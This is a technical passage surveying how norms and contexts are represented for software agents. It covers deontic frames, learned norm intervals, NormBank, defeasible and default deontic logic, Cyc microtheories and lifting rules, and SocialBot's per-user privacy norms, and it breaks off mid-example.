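In a multi-agent system, software agents from different owners may join and leave, so a norm usually addresses a role instead of a named agent. In 2009, Wamberto Vasconcelos, Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman represented a norm as a deontic formula, which specifies an agent and a role, together with the times when the norm is declared, becomes active and expires.

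OWL-POLAR, the policy language whose "query freezing" resembles Olson's entailment test, uses conditions instead of fixed times. In simplified form, the ward rule would be:

```
activation:  ?v is visiting and ?p is a patient on the ward
addressee:   ?v, in the role of visitor
modality:    forbidden
action:      ?v photographs ?p
expiry:      ?p consents to being photographed by ?v
```

A patient's consent doesn't quite work as an expiry condition, because the patient can withdraw it. The ban then has to come back, so the system needs a way to reactivate an expired norm. A program that uses norm frames avoids this problem by checking the context for each action, as long as someone updates the record of consent.

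Expiry is more useful for obligations. If someone says "Tell my children by Friday", a program that stores the deadline separately can check on Friday whether the agent told them and record a violation if it did not, whereas a norm frame would leave no such record.

Many agent systems also attach sanctions to norms. In a 2018 survey in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Journal of Applied Logics), Alechina, Dastani and Logan distinguish two ways to enforce a norm. Regimentation makes violations impossible, for example by building the norms into how an agent makes decisions. With sanctions, an agent can break a norm and the system responds afterwards, which works only if the system can observe the violation.

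Karli's agent is an example of regimentation because it checks her norms before it acts, so her norm frames need no sanction slot. Visitors to a ward are not regimented, so the hospital needs a response when someone takes a forbidden photograph. Karli's frames don't specify what her agent should do if it shares something by mistake, so it might need a response too.

### Norms learned by watching

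The schemes so far assume that someone has stated the rule. A robot on the ward might have only a sign and the behaviour of other people to go on. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, therefore attach an interval to each norm. After some time on the ward, a robot might have these two:

```
Forbidden  [0.8, 0.95]  on the ward: photograph a patient
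Permitted  [0.2, 0.9]   on the ward, patient consents:
                        photograph a patient
```

The middle of the interval is the robot's estimate of how likely the label is to apply, and a wider interval means the robot has less evidence. The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence. The ban here has a narrow interval near 1, while the permission has a wide one because the robot has hardly ever seen a patient consent. In Sarathy and colleagues' own example, the ban on yelling in a library has the interval [0.9, 1], and the ban on talking has [0.3, 0.6].

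These systems store evidence separately from norms. The evidence can come from a patron, a librarian or a sign. Each source is weighted by its reliability, and its evidence can support a norm, count against it or leave it open. The learned norm contains only the resulting interval, so it doesn't show whether a ban on photography came from a hospital sign or from visitors who happened not to take pictures.

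In a study of how much norms depend on context, 100 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes and said what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. The analysis kept the seven most common answers of each type for each scene. Among these, 95% of the things one is supposed to do and 84% of the things one is allowed to do appeared for only one scene. This supports giving norms a context. But the figures probably exaggerate how much norms differ between places, because people who see a picture of a library will mention what is special about libraries, and few would think to write that one is allowed to breathe.

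Sarathy and colleagues also use the term "norm frame", but they mean a set of norms that share a context and a deontic operator, such as all the prohibitions that apply in the library.

Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, use a much simpler record. O(a, s, t) means that action a is obligatory in state s during task t, and P(a, s, t) means that it is permitted. Their program learns these from demonstrations, which it assumes are free of violations:

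- If every demonstrator takes the same action in a state, that action is obligatory there.
- If demonstrators take different actions in a state, all of those actions are permitted.
- Any action that nobody takes is forbidden, unless there is evidence or an instruction to the contrary.

The aim is to make reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, faster and safer. The program needs to experiment only in states where it has a choice, and only with actions it has seen.

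On the ward, if no demonstrator ever photographs a patient, the program will correctly treat photography as forbidden. The exception for patients who consent is harder to learn. If only one demonstrator has reached a state in which a patient has consented, and that demonstrator took a photograph, the program records an obligation to photograph the patient. It corrects this to a permission only after another demonstrator does something else in the same state. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that what their program records as an obligation may just be the best action available.

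A second algorithm looks for steps that all demonstrations share. For example, it can learn from shoppers who take different routes through a supermarket that a shopper must at some point have a basket and must later have paid. These rules are still obligations, and neither algorithm produces a general ban with an exception.

### 155,000 norms in words

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, collected about 155,000 norms as text for language models to learn from. Each norm is a behaviour in a setting, with constraints on the surroundings and on the roles, attributes and other behaviours of the people present. In this scheme, the ward rule would be two entries:

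| Setting | Behaviour | Constraints | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | Photograph a patient | The person's role is "visitor" | Unexpected |
| Hospital | Photograph a patient | The person's role is "visitor" and the patient consents | Okay |

The researchers used GPT-3, an early language model, to generate roles and behaviours, then asked paid annotators in the United States when each behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Asking this way brings out exceptions because the annotators have to think of different circumstances for the same behaviour.

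The label "unexpected" covers both what is forbidden or taboo and what is merely very unlikely, which a norm frame keeps separate. Photographing a patient would get the same label whether the hospital had banned it or nobody ever wanted to do it. Ziems and colleagues chose the labels to describe social life without prescribing anything, but an agent that must obey rules needs to distinguish the two.

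The NormBank paper gives an example that is a problem for any system that combines simple permissions. It is usually fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but a waiter who is working should not. If a programmer stored the two permissions as norm frames, both would be active for the working waiter, and the program would allow the drink unless the programmer also stored the prohibition. NormBank can contain an entry for the combination, but no collection can contain every combination, so the researchers also trained models to extend it to new situations.

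When other annotators evaluated the entries, a majority judged only about half of them fully correct. Some disagreements came from differences in background. For example, one annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected. An entry doesn't record whose view it represents, so a program can't tell which of the two judgements to use.

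### Rules without a record for each norm

Some logics express the ward rule in one or two lines with no slots at all. Defeasible deontic logic, as Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, presents it, has strict rules, which allow no exceptions, as well as defeasible ones. It also has defeaters, which can block a conclusion but can't establish one. The ward rule needs a defeasible rule and a defeater:

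```
visitor, patient_on_ward  =>  not photograph   (obligation)
consent                   ~>  photograph       (defeater)
```

The first line makes it obligatory not to take photographs, and the second blocks that obligation if there is consent. Neufeld calls an explicit exception of this kind a strong permission. But a defeater proves nothing by itself, so consent only prevents the program from proving that the photograph is forbidden.

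The symbols in these rules stand for whole statements and contain no variables. As written, `consent` from any one patient on the ward would permit photographs of all of them. A programmer would need separate symbols and rules for each patient, or a program that generates them from the current situation. This is a limit of Neufeld's version rather than the whole approach, since the translated telecoms code in the last section used rules of the same family with variables.

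Neufeld also includes constitutive norms, which define one thing as counting as another. For example, "turning right counts as proceeding" allows a permission to turn right at a red light to work as an exception to "Do not proceed at a red light". The ward might need "filming counts as photographing". In NextKB, a `genls` fact would express this, but it would be part of the background knowledge instead of the hospital's rules, which matters if another hospital treats filming differently.

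The default deontic logic of Piazza and Sabatini stays closest to the English. Norms are rules of inference, each of which carries two lists: what must follow from the available information for the rule to apply, and what must not. Their example is that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes that contain verses of scripture) unless it is night. For the ward:

```
must follow:      visitor, patient_on_ward
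must not follow:  consent
conclusion:       not photograph
```

"Unless" has a place of its own here, so one rule is enough. As in van Kralingen's version, though, consent only removes the ban.

These logics make it easier to prove what follows from a set of norms, but they have no natural place for facts *about* a norm. A programmer could label the lines and keep a separate file of who issued each one and when, which would make the labelled lines records much like the frames.

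### Which slots the law needs

The table compares what the schemes can represent. "As a condition" means that a time can be one of the circumstances in which a norm holds, but the system doesn't treat it as a deadline.

| Scheme | Addressee | Source | Time limits | Sanction | Power to change norms | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olson's norm frame | Within other slots | Microtheory and original sentence | As a condition | No | No | No |
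| Statute frames | Yes | Yes | Within the act | As another norm | Yes | No |
| FLINT and eFLINT | Yes | Quoted text in FLINT | Through events | As a new duty | Yes | No |
| LegalRuleML | Yes | Yes, with authority | Yes | Yes | Names the authority | Rival readings only |
| Agent-system tuples | Yes | No | Yes | In some systems | No | No |
| Sarathy and colleagues | No | With the evidence | No | No | No | Yes |
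| Scheutz and Little | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| NormBank | By role | No | As a condition | No | No | No |
| Defeasible deontic logic | No | No | No | In some versions | No | No |
| Default deontic logic | No | No | As a condition | No | No | No |

The legal schemes record source and authority in the most detail because a legal rule is binding only if whoever made it had the power to do so. If a nurse tells a visitor to hand over a phone, the visitor can ask which rule requires this and whether the hospital had the authority to make it. If the hospital didn't, the rule has no force, even if it is clearly written.

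A rule's source can also determine which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. OASIS, citing the legal theorists Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, notes that a detailed local regulation might not override a more general constitutional norm. A program that compared only the contents of the two rules could pick the wrong one. When a legislature amends a section of a statute, someone also has to find every rule that came from that section, which requires a record of each rule's source.

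A household assistant often doesn't need all this. Karli is the speaker, the authority and the only source of her norms about her own records, so the name of her microtheory identifies all three. She doesn't need to cite an earlier rule entitling her to keep her prescriptions private, and she can change her norms just by saying so.

This works as long as people speak only about their own affairs. Suppose Karli's son, now a teenager, tells the agent, "You can tell my coach what Mum is taking." The program can store this in his microtheory as an accurate record of what he permits. But nothing in the frame shows that the decision isn't his to make, so the program has to get that information from somewhere else. An assistant on the ward would have the same problem with an unconscious patient, because it would have to know whether a husband, a daughter or a court-appointed guardian can consent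 to the photograph.

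## Microtheories: statements that are true from one point of view

A nurse named Ana works at a hospital whose code of conduct allows staff to accept small gifts from patients. She also belongs to a professional association whose code forbids this. Both codes apply when a patient at the hospital offers her a small gift, so a programmer can't separate them by giving each one a different place or time.

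A knowledge base that uses classical logic can't hold both. If P stands for "Accepting gifts is permissible", the hospital's code supplies P and the association's code supplies ¬P. P implies that either P is true or nurses may sell patients' medicines, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. But ¬P rules out the first part, so nurses may sell patients' medicines. The same two steps prove any other statement, including that nurses may not sell patients' medicines.

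The damage would be smaller in NextKB, because reasoning with Horn clauses has no step that adds an "or". The program would prove only that Ana may accept a gift and that she may not. Norm frames delay the contradiction further, because `(evaluation norm1 Optional)` and `(evaluation norm2 Impermissible)` describe different norms and can both be true. The contradiction appears when the program uses the frames to work out whether Ana may take the chocolates.

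The usual remedy is to record whose code each statement belongs to. "According to the hospital, P" and "According to the association, ¬P" are consistent.

### Truth in a context

In *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), the computer scientist John McCarthy writes the relation as ist(c, p), meaning that the proposition p is true in the context c. He took this notation from R. V. Guha's 1991 doctoral thesis because Guha had already built it into Cyc. The `ist-Information` predicate in Olson's language rules expresses the same relation.

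One of McCarthy's examples uses two men named Holmes:

- ist(Sherlock Holmes stories, "Holmes is a detective")
- ist(U.S. legal history, "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice")

A context can leave a question without an answer. The judge's mother was born a Jackson, which would be true in the context of legal history even if nobody alive knew it. In the context of the stories, the maiden name of the detective's mother has no value. So when ist(c, p) is false, it doesn't follow that ist(c, ¬p) is true.

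A program reasons with ist by entering and leaving contexts. If it has ist(c, p), it can enter c and treat p as an ordinary fact. If it then infers q from p, it can leave c and record ist(c, q). McCarthy compares this to assuming something for the sake of a proof, except that a context may rest on assumptions that nobody could list in full.

Contexts are also objects in the language, so a program can store facts about them, such as who issued a code and when. These facts need a context of their own, which needs another, and so on without end. McCarthy considers the regress harmless. His later paper *A Logical AI Approach to Context* (1996) argues that there is no universal context, since people can always generalize the concepts they have used so far.

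Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense, and for five years his team put every statement into a single flat collection. In *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, Lenat (1998) recalls that this became increasingly difficult. In 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, the team divided it into hundreds of contexts. Guha did most of the work of implementing the mechanism they used.

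Cyc's contexts are called microtheories. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, defines a microtheory in its glossary entry *Microtheory* as a group of statements that belong together because they share assumptions. Each microtheory has to be consistent, but the knowledge base as a whole does not. The notes *Microtheories* give the example of a system that has both a naive theory of physics and a formal one that contradicts it.

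Each stored statement is in exactly one microtheory. If two microtheories contain the same sentence, Cyc counts it as two statements, so deleting one leaves the other in place.

### Inheritance

Ana's hospital and her association agree about most things, including what a gift is. A programmer can put the shared knowledge in one microtheory and let the others inherit it. The norms here are single statements instead of frames to keep the example short.

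```
In HealthcareMt:
  (genls AcceptingChocolates AcceptingGifts)
  (<== (permissible ?narrow)
       (genls ?narrow ?wide) (permissible ?wide))
  (<== (impermissible ?narrow)
       (genls ?narrow ?wide) (impermissible ?wide))

In HospitalMt:
  (permissible AcceptingGifts)

In NursesMt:
  (impermissible AcceptingGifts)
```

The two rules pass a judgment about one type of act down to its subtypes. Two more lines set up the inheritance:

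```
(genlMt HospitalMt HealthcareMt)
(genlMt NursesMt HealthcareMt)
```

In a `genlMt` fact, the microtheory that inherits comes first. `(genlMt HospitalMt HealthcareMt)` means that everything stored in `HealthcareMt` is also available in `HospitalMt`. The order is easy to get wrong because the first set in a `genls` fact, such as `(genls Dog Animal)`, is part of the second, whereas the first microtheory in a `genlMt` fact includes the statements of the second. A more general microtheory contains fewer statements, because it can contain only what is true in all the microtheories that inherit from it.

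The program's answers now depend on where it asks:

| Microtheory | Can it prove that accepting chocolates is permissible? | Impermissible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `HealthcareMt` | No | No |
| `HospitalMt` | Yes | No |
| `NursesMt` | No | Yes |

In `HospitalMt`, the program combines the hospital's own norm with the inherited fact that accepting chocolates is a way of accepting a gift. A microtheory inherits only from those above it, so the program does not apply the association's ban in `HospitalMt`.

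Descriptions of `genlMt` differ on whether a child microtheory can override what it inherits. Olson and colleagues define it as inheriting all the parent's facts. Lenat treats inheritance as a default, so a statement in a more specific context can override an inherited one that it contradicts. This fits Cyc's contents because, as Lenat (1995) points out, everyday statements are true only by default. Suppose `HealthcareMt` permits staff to accept thank-you cards and the association forbids even those. In `NursesMt`, the ban overrides the permission if inheritance is a default, but contradicts it if all facts are inherited.

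Lenat later criticized `genlMt` for being vague, because it could express different kinds of relationships. It could connect the United States in the 1920s to the United States in the twentieth century, where the child covers a shorter period, or human activities to animal activities, where the child has a narrower range of actors. It could also connect Newtonian physics to naive physics, where the child is more accurate. In that case, the Newtonian microtheory must override some of what it would otherwise inherit, or it would include the mistakes of naive physics.

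### Lifting a statement out of its context

`genlMt` copies statements without changing them. This works for a fact about chocolates, but other statements change meaning when copied. Suppose Karli tells her agent at Eastgate Hospital on 3 March 2026, "My husband is here today." If the agent copied that sentence into its general knowledge, the sentence would probably be false the next day, and "my husband" would no longer refer to anyone in particular.

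A lifting rule carries a statement from one context to another and rewrites it if necessary. For Karli's sentence, the program has to look up three values in the context of the conversation:

| Words | What the program looks up | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| My husband | The speaker, then that person's husband | Sam |
| Here | The place of the conversation | Eastgate Hospital |
| Today | The date of the conversation | 3 March 2026 |

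The lifted statement is that Sam is at Eastgate Hospital on 3 March 2026, which stays true whoever repeats it and whenever they do. McCarthy gives a general rule for the date:

ist(specialize-time(t, c), p) ≡ ist(c, at-time(t, p))

A statement p is true in the version of context c that is limited to time t if and only if it is true in c that p holds at time t. Statements in the limited context don't have to mention the time, because the rule adds it when a system moves them into c.

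Norms need more care, because a lifting rule that always substitutes the current value would get some of them wrong. If Karli says, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking", replacing "my husband" with "Sam" would leave Sam with the permission after a divorce. Her norm frame keeps the description, with `(husbandOf Karli ?hubby)` in its context slot, so the permission applies to whoever her husband is at the time. In "No visitors today", "today" should become a date, but "Today's password is for staff only" might state a rule for every day.

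A word can need two translations within a single sentence. McCarthy's example is "Yes, John McCarthy is at Stanford University, but he's not at Stanford today." The first "at" means he works there, and the second means he is physically present. The philosopher W. V. Quine described "eternal sentences" that don't depend on context. McCarthy doubts that any language could express them. He proposes only to lift everything in a discussion into one context above the others, and someone may later need to go beyond that context too.

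A statement can also depend on unstated assumptions. In Lenat's example, followers of the Heaven's Gate cult believed that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. An editorial in the *New York Times* couldn't repeat this as a fact, but it could report that, if the cult's beliefs were right, a UFO was behind the comet. The lifting rule turns an assumption of the cult's context into a condition in the editorial's context.

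The same statement may need different conditions in different places. Lenat imagines a microtheory about infantry combat in which every person is a male infantry soldier unless stated otherwise. It contains the rule that almost everyone over 30 has a wife. The rule has to change when it moves:

- In a military context that doesn't assume people are male, it becomes "almost every man over 30 has a wife".
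- In a civilian context that does assume people are male, it becomes "almost every infantry soldier over 30 has a wife".
- In a context that assumes neither, it becomes "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife".

If nobody knows which assumptions matter, the program can attach all of them as conditions. This is logically safe but produces very long rules.

All these rules depend on someone describing the contexts in advance, but people often settle the context as they talk. "Here" might mean this bed, this ward or this hospital, and a program can't look up the right one if the speakers haven't yet made it clear.

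### Belief operators, bridge rules and named graphs

Philosophers have an older way to attach a statement to a point of view. In the modal logic of belief, B(k, p) means that Karli believes p, and it is true when p holds in every possible world compatible with her beliefs. It follows that she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs. A microtheory contains only what someone has stored and what the program has proved, so it can leave out some of those consequences.

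A belief operator can express uncertainty about someone's views. B(k, p) ∨ B(k, q) means that Karli believes p or believes q, but we don't know which. A program that only stores Karli's beliefs in her microtheory can't record this. It could store p ∨ q, but that would mean that Karli herself doesn't know which is true. The full language of ist can express the difference, because an outer context can contain ist(k, p) ∨ ist(k, q).

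The advantage of ist is that contexts are objects, so a single formula can cover all of them:

∀c (HospitalCode(c) → ist(c, "Selling patients' medicines is impermissible"))

Standard belief operators have fixed labels, so they would need a separate formula for each hospital. McCarthy says the simplest approach is to treat ist as a modal operator, as Saša Buvač and Ian Mason did, but that applications to language, databases and common sense need a lot more. However, Giuseppe Attardi and Maria Simi showed that the kind of lifting rules McCarthy and Guha wanted can lead to paradoxes unless the logic restricts them.

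Fausto Giunchiglia and colleagues developed multi-context systems, which have no outer context. Each context is a separate theory with its own language and even its own logic. Bridge rules connect them:

`hospital: permissible(gifts)  =>  rota: showGiftIcon(ana)`

A bridge rule can require the staff rota to show a gift icon beside Ana's name if the hospital's code permits gifts. The rota doesn't need a word for "permissible", so bridge rules suit programs that different people built separately. However, bridge rules lie outside every context, so in the basic version no context can contain a general statement about all the others.

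Named graphs are the simplest of these devices. The semantic web is a plan for publishing data that programs can combine, mostly in a format called RDF, where every statement has three parts. Two websites can use the same vocabulary with slightly different assumptions, so in 2004 Guha, Rob McCool and Richard Fikes proposed a context mechanism with lifting rules for the semantic web. Carroll, Bizer and colleagues rejected this as too complex in *Named Graphs, Provenance and Trust* (2005). It would have required a lot of new work from everyone who had already built RDF software.

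Carroll and colleagues instead define a named graph as a pair (n, g), where g is a set of RDF statements and n is a web identifier that names it. In one of their examples, a graph contains a woman's email address and a statement that nobody may use the graph for marketing. Another graph records who wrote the first one and when. A program can merge graphs, but merging only adds statements. Each application decides which graphs to trust. Named graphs have no lifting rules, so nothing changes "my husband" to "Sam". A W3C working-group proposal for contexts in RDF would have let a context inherit from one or more parents.

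Most lines of a norm frame fit this format because they have three parts, as in `(evaluation norm1 Impermissible)`. The contents of the behaviour slot don't fit, because RDF has no direct way to put a conjunction with shared variables inside a statement.

| Approach | Main strength | Main weakness | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microtheories with `genlMt` | Separate views with shared background | Statements move only unchanged | A search of the ancestors, then ordinary inference |
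| ist with general lifting rules | Translation, and statements about all contexts | Paradoxes, unless the logic restricts the rules | No method is certain to finish |
| Belief operator | Uncertainty about what someone believes | Believers know every consequence of their beliefs | PSPACE-complete for several believers |
| Multi-context systems | A different language in each context | No general statements about contexts | NP-complete |
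| Named graphs | Source, date and signature | No rewriting or overriding | Little more than a search of one graph |

The figures for belief operators and multi-context systems apply to propositional logic, which has no quantifiers. NP-complete problems are about as hard as checking whether an ordinary propositional formula can be true, and PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder. These are worst cases, and many real questions take much less computation. But Lenat reports that lifting in Cyc took so much computation in practice that the team only ever permitted trivial special cases.

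### Two parents that disagree

Ana is bound by both codes, so a programmer might give her a microtheory that inherits from both:

```
(genlMt AnaMt HospitalMt)
(genlMt AnaMt NursesMt)
```

Each parent is consistent, but the program can now prove in `AnaMt` that accepting chocolates is both permissible and impermissible. Letting a child override its parents doesn't resolve the contradiction, because Ana has said nothing herself and neither parent is more specific than the other.

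With norm frames, the outcome would depend on time stamps, because under Olson and colleagues' rules the later of two active norms with the same behaviour takes precedence. This makes sense when one person changes her mind, but with two organizations, Ana's duties would depend on which code the programmer entered last.

A programmer could rank the parents, if there is a reason to put one code above the other. Another option is to remove the `genlMt` links and store facts about the codes:

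```
(ist-Information HospitalMt (permissible AcceptingGifts))
(ist-Information NursesMt (impermissible AcceptingGifts))
```

These two statements are consistent, and the program can use them to report that Ana's codes disagree. It could also recommend following the stricter code, which works for gifts because refusing them breaks neither code. That advice would fail if the hospital required something that the association forbade. Microtheories can't determine which organization Ana should obey, so someone has to decide.

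### Conclusions that disappear

With ordinary rules, adding a parent gives a microtheory more conclusions and never fewer. Negation as failure changes this. Suppose the programmer adds a permissive closure rule to `HealthcareMt`:

```
(<== (permissible ?act)
     (uninferredSentence (impermissible ?act)))
```

An act is now permissible if the program can't prove that it is impermissible. A staffing agency has its own microtheory, `AgencyMt`, which inherits only from `HealthcareMt`. There is no rule about gifts in either, so the program concludes that agency nurses may accept chocolates. Then the agency adopts the association's code, and the programmer adds one line:

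`(genlMt AgencyMt NursesMt)`

The program can now prove that accepting chocolates is impermissible, so the permission disappears, although nobody has deleted anything. If the program saved its earlier answer, it has to find and withdraw it.

A child microtheory inherits its parent's stored statements, but not necessarily its conclusions. For example, accepting chocolates is permissible by default in `HealthcareMt` but not in its child `NursesMt`. Olson and colleagues write that the parent's contents are a subset of the child's, which is true only of the stored statements.

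A programmer could make the conclusion stable by fixing the search to `HealthcareMt`, so that the rule means "impermissible can't be proved in `HealthcareMt`". The permission would then survive when `AgencyMt` gains its new parent. But `AgencyMt` would also inherit the association's ban, so the program would prove both the permission and the ban, which is worse here than losing the permission.

Adding a parent microtheory can do more harm under prohibitive closure, because a permission in the parent can remove a ban. One mistaken `genlMt` link could authorize an agent to share information it had been keeping private.

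### How finely to divide the knowledge

The rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella" assumes, among many other things, that the person has a free hand and isn't about to go swimming. Akman and Surav (1996) observe in *Steps toward Formalizing Context* that long axioms that spell out such assumptions are inconvenient, but an adversary can quibble with short ones. A microtheory lets a programmer state the shared assumptions once and keep each rule short.

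Lenat reports that statements in specialized contexts were simpler, and that people entering knowledge could often copy and edit a similar statement nearby. He credits contexts with making a knowledge base of Cyc's size possible. But choosing or creating the right context for each new statement took effort that offset these gains. Some people ignored the mechanism, which produced a few enormous contexts. Others put statements in the wrong place, which led to wrong answers and a lot of debugging.

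Very large microtheories bring back the original problem of long rules and irrelevant facts, while very small ones separate statements that the program needs to combine. Suppose the hospital's finance microtheory contains a rule that staff must declare any gift worth more than £50, and the ward's records contain the fact that a patient gave Ana a £200 watch. If `AnaMt` inherits from only one of them, the program won't conclude that she must declare the watch, and it won't report an error.

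Lenat says that very little work was ever done to record the assumptions themselves. Cyc could do so little lifting that writing them down had few immediate benefits. But without a list of assumptions, a lifting rule that turns them into conditions can't work.

By 1998, Cyc had thousands of contexts, and Lenat proposed to describe each one by its position on twelve dimensions. These included time, place, culture, topic, level of detail and who believes or wants the contents to be true. Someone entering a statement would choose twelve values instead of searching a long list of names. Even ten values per dimension would give a trillion possible positions, so most would never need a name.

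A system for storing people's norms can avoid much of this by giving each person one microtheory. It still has to handle the other dimensions, since Karli may have different rules at work and at home. A programmer could create `KarliAtWorkMt` and `KarliAtHomeMt`, but then a norm that she stated at home and meant to apply everywhere would be missing from `KarliAtWorkMt`. If the system instead keeps all her norms in one microtheory and puts "at work" in the context slot only where needed, a norm without that condition applies in both places.

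## One microtheory for each agent

SocialBot, the agent that Olson and colleagues used in their experiment, talks to members of a university computer science department through Microsoft Teams. It learns what people like to eat, drink and study, and passes this on to colleagues who ask. Each user has a separate microtheory. Karli's has the name `(SocialModelMtFn Karli)`, where `SocialModelMtFn` is a function that takes a person and returns SocialBot's model of that person. (A simplified plan in the 2026 paper writes only `Karli`, so the same name stands for a woman and for a set of statements about her.)

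If Karli has told SocialBot "I like AI" and "You must share my likes about AI", her microtheory contains these statements:

```
(likesType Karli ArtificialIntelligence)

(isa norm1 Norm)
(eventIntroducedNorm s1 norm1)
(evaluation norm1 Obligatory)
(context norm1 (and))
(behavior norm1
  (and (isa ?act RevealingPreference-Likes)
       (preferenceOf ?act Karli)
       (senderOfInfo ?act SelfToken-Indexical)
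       (preferenceAbout ?act ArtificialIntelligence)))
```

The first line is a preference and the rest is a norm frame. When Jan, another user, asks what Karli likes, SocialBot uses the frame to prove a different kind of statement in the same microtheory:

```
(permissible
  (and (isa ?act RevealingPreference-Likes)
       (preferenceOf ?act Karli)
       (senderOfInfo ?act SelfToken-Indexical)
       (preferenceAbout ?act ArtificialIntelligence)
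       (recipientOfInfo ?act Jan))
  (and))
```

The predicates `permissible` and `impermissible` each take a behaviour and a context. In Karli's microtheory, `(permissible b c)` means that Karli believes b is permissible in c. Here b is SocialBot telling Jan that Karli likes AI. Karli never mentioned Jan, but telling Jan is one way of sharing what she likes. The context is empty to keep the example short, but in a real conversation SocialBot would fill it with the facts of that conversation.

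`SelfToken-Indexical` stands for SocialBot, even though the statements are in Karli's microtheory. The microtheory is more like a set of notes about Karli, written from SocialBot's position, than a transcript of her thoughts, where "self" would mean Karli. If a programmer copied the statements to another program, the token would refer to that program, which would gain a permission that Karli gave only to SocialBot. To prevent this, a lifting rule would have to replace the token with SocialBot's name before the statements were copied.

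### No slot for the holder

In the 2024 calculus by Olson and colleagues, each norm is a tuple that includes the agent who holds it, the behaviour, the context and the operator. A norm frame doesn't need to include the agent, because its microtheory identifies who holds the norm.

Leaving out the holder makes the rules simpler. To find exceptions to one of Karli's permissions, a rule searches for prohibitions with this line:

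`(isa ?proh Prohibition)`

The line doesn't need to specify whose prohibition it is, because the search covers only Karli's microtheory and any it inherits from. With tuples, the rule would need the same variable for the holder in both the permission and the prohibition. If a programmer forgot this, a prohibition from Jan could cancel a permission from Karli.

Separate microtheories also let a program ask the same question about two people and get two answers. But a rule that mentions both people has to reach into both microtheories. Suppose Karli and Jan rent a flat together, and an agent may give out the door code only if both of them allow it:

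```
(<== (mayGiveCode ?flat ?act)
     (tenantsOf ?flat ?x ?y)
     (ist-Information (SocialModelMtFn ?x)
                      (permissible ?act (and)))
     (ist-Information (SocialModelMtFn ?y)
                      (permissible ?act (and))))
```

This rule doesn't belong in either woman's microtheory, because neither woman holds it as a norm. With tuples, the rule could mention both holders directly and would not need `ist-Information`.

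Olson uses a predicate of this kind in another part of the 2025 dissertation:

`(normativeBelief <agents-mt> <behavior> <context> <deontic>)`

The first argument names the microtheory of whoever holds the belief. The last argument is the judgment, so a program can leave it open to ask what Karli thinks of an act. With `permissible` and `impermissible`, the judgment is the predicate, so the same question requires a query with an open predicate, which takes much more computation.

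Some rules concern everyone. Coumes, Paris and colleagues (2025), in *Qiana*, present a logic in which variables can stand for contexts and for whole formulas. It can express "everyone knows everything Alice says" in one line:

∀x ∀φ (ist(says(Alice), φ) → ist(knows(x), φ))

The logic works with ordinary theorem provers. If a conclusion follows, a prover can eventually find the proof, but if it doesn't follow, the search may never end.

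### What Karli said and what she thinks

A norm frame records testimony given at a particular time. Karli said the sentence `s1`, and that remains true even if she later changes her mind. A `permissible` statement is SocialBot's estimate of what she thinks now, which it works out from her frames when it needs an answer.

The estimate can be wrong even if the frame is right, because people leave exceptions unsaid and sometimes say things they don't believe. Olson gives the examples of a barista who yells at a customer to put on shoes just after being scolded by the boss, and a meat-eater who, because there are vegans in the room, says that eating animals is wrong. People's behavior is not a reliable check either, since the barista may sincerely think that everyone should wear shoes and still go barefoot.

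In the 2024 calculus, Olson and colleagues write Ïmp, with two dots, to mean that someone *said* a behaviour is impermissible, and Imp to mean that they *believe* it is. They call this distinction critical for working out which statements override which.

Suppose SocialBot saved its conclusions as if Karli had stated them. Jan asks whether Karli likes AI before Karli has said anything about privacy. SocialBot assumes that whatever Karli hasn't permitted is forbidden, so it concludes that telling Jan is impermissible and saves this as one of Karli's prohibitions. The next day Karli says, "You may share my likes." Under the published rules, a specific prohibition is an exception to a general permission, whichever came first. SocialBot would now share any of Karli's likes with anyone, except that it wouldn't tell Jan that Karli likes AI. If it stored Karli's testimony separately from its own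 beliefs, the earlier conclusion would have no further effect, so the new permission would cover Jan too.

The opposite mistake is to treat everything Karli says as a belief she holds. If she says "You may share my likes" in March and "Do not share my likes" in June, both frames correctly record what she said, but nobody could consistently believe both. The calculus assumes that people don't hold inconsistent normative beliefs. Olson therefore takes a conflict to mean that the speaker has changed her mind, or that the program inferred too much from her earlier words.

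The rules treat these two explanations alike, which is reasonable for deciding what to do next, but the difference matters for judging what SocialBot did in April, when it told Jan about Karli's likes. SocialBot did nothing wrong if Karli later changed her mind, but if it had inferred too much, it told Jan something she never wanted to share.

Coumes and colleagues use two contexts for each person, one for what the person says and one for what the person believes. Their logic can allow contradictions within a context, which suits a record of testimony. With separate contexts, a programmer could write a rule that infers beliefs from statements, and not apply it when the speaker's boss is listening. In SocialBot, the frames and the inferred beliefs share a microtheory, and the rules that connect them treat the speaker as sincere.

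### Are they Karli's beliefs?

Some of these conclusions are clearly not beliefs. SocialBot concludes that a new user who has said nothing about privacy believes it is impermissible to tell anyone that the user likes soup. If a programmer changes the default from prohibitive to permissive closure, SocialBot concludes that the same user believes the opposite. The default is a policy for cases where SocialBot has no evidence, so it would be more accurate to record the user's view as unknown and still refuse to answer.

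It is harder to judge a conclusion that depends on something Karli did say. Suppose she takes several drugs and has lost track of what each one is for. She says, "You may tell people what prescriptions I take," and also, "Do not tell anyone about my heart condition." One of the drugs is digoxin, which doctors prescribe for heart problems. Karli doesn't know this, but the program's background knowledge contains two relevant facts:

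```
(genls RevealingDigoxin RevealingPrescription)
(genls RevealingDigoxin RevealingHeartCondition)
```

A colleague asks what Karli takes. The program then reasons as follows:

1. Revealing the digoxin reveals a prescription, so Karli's permission covers it.
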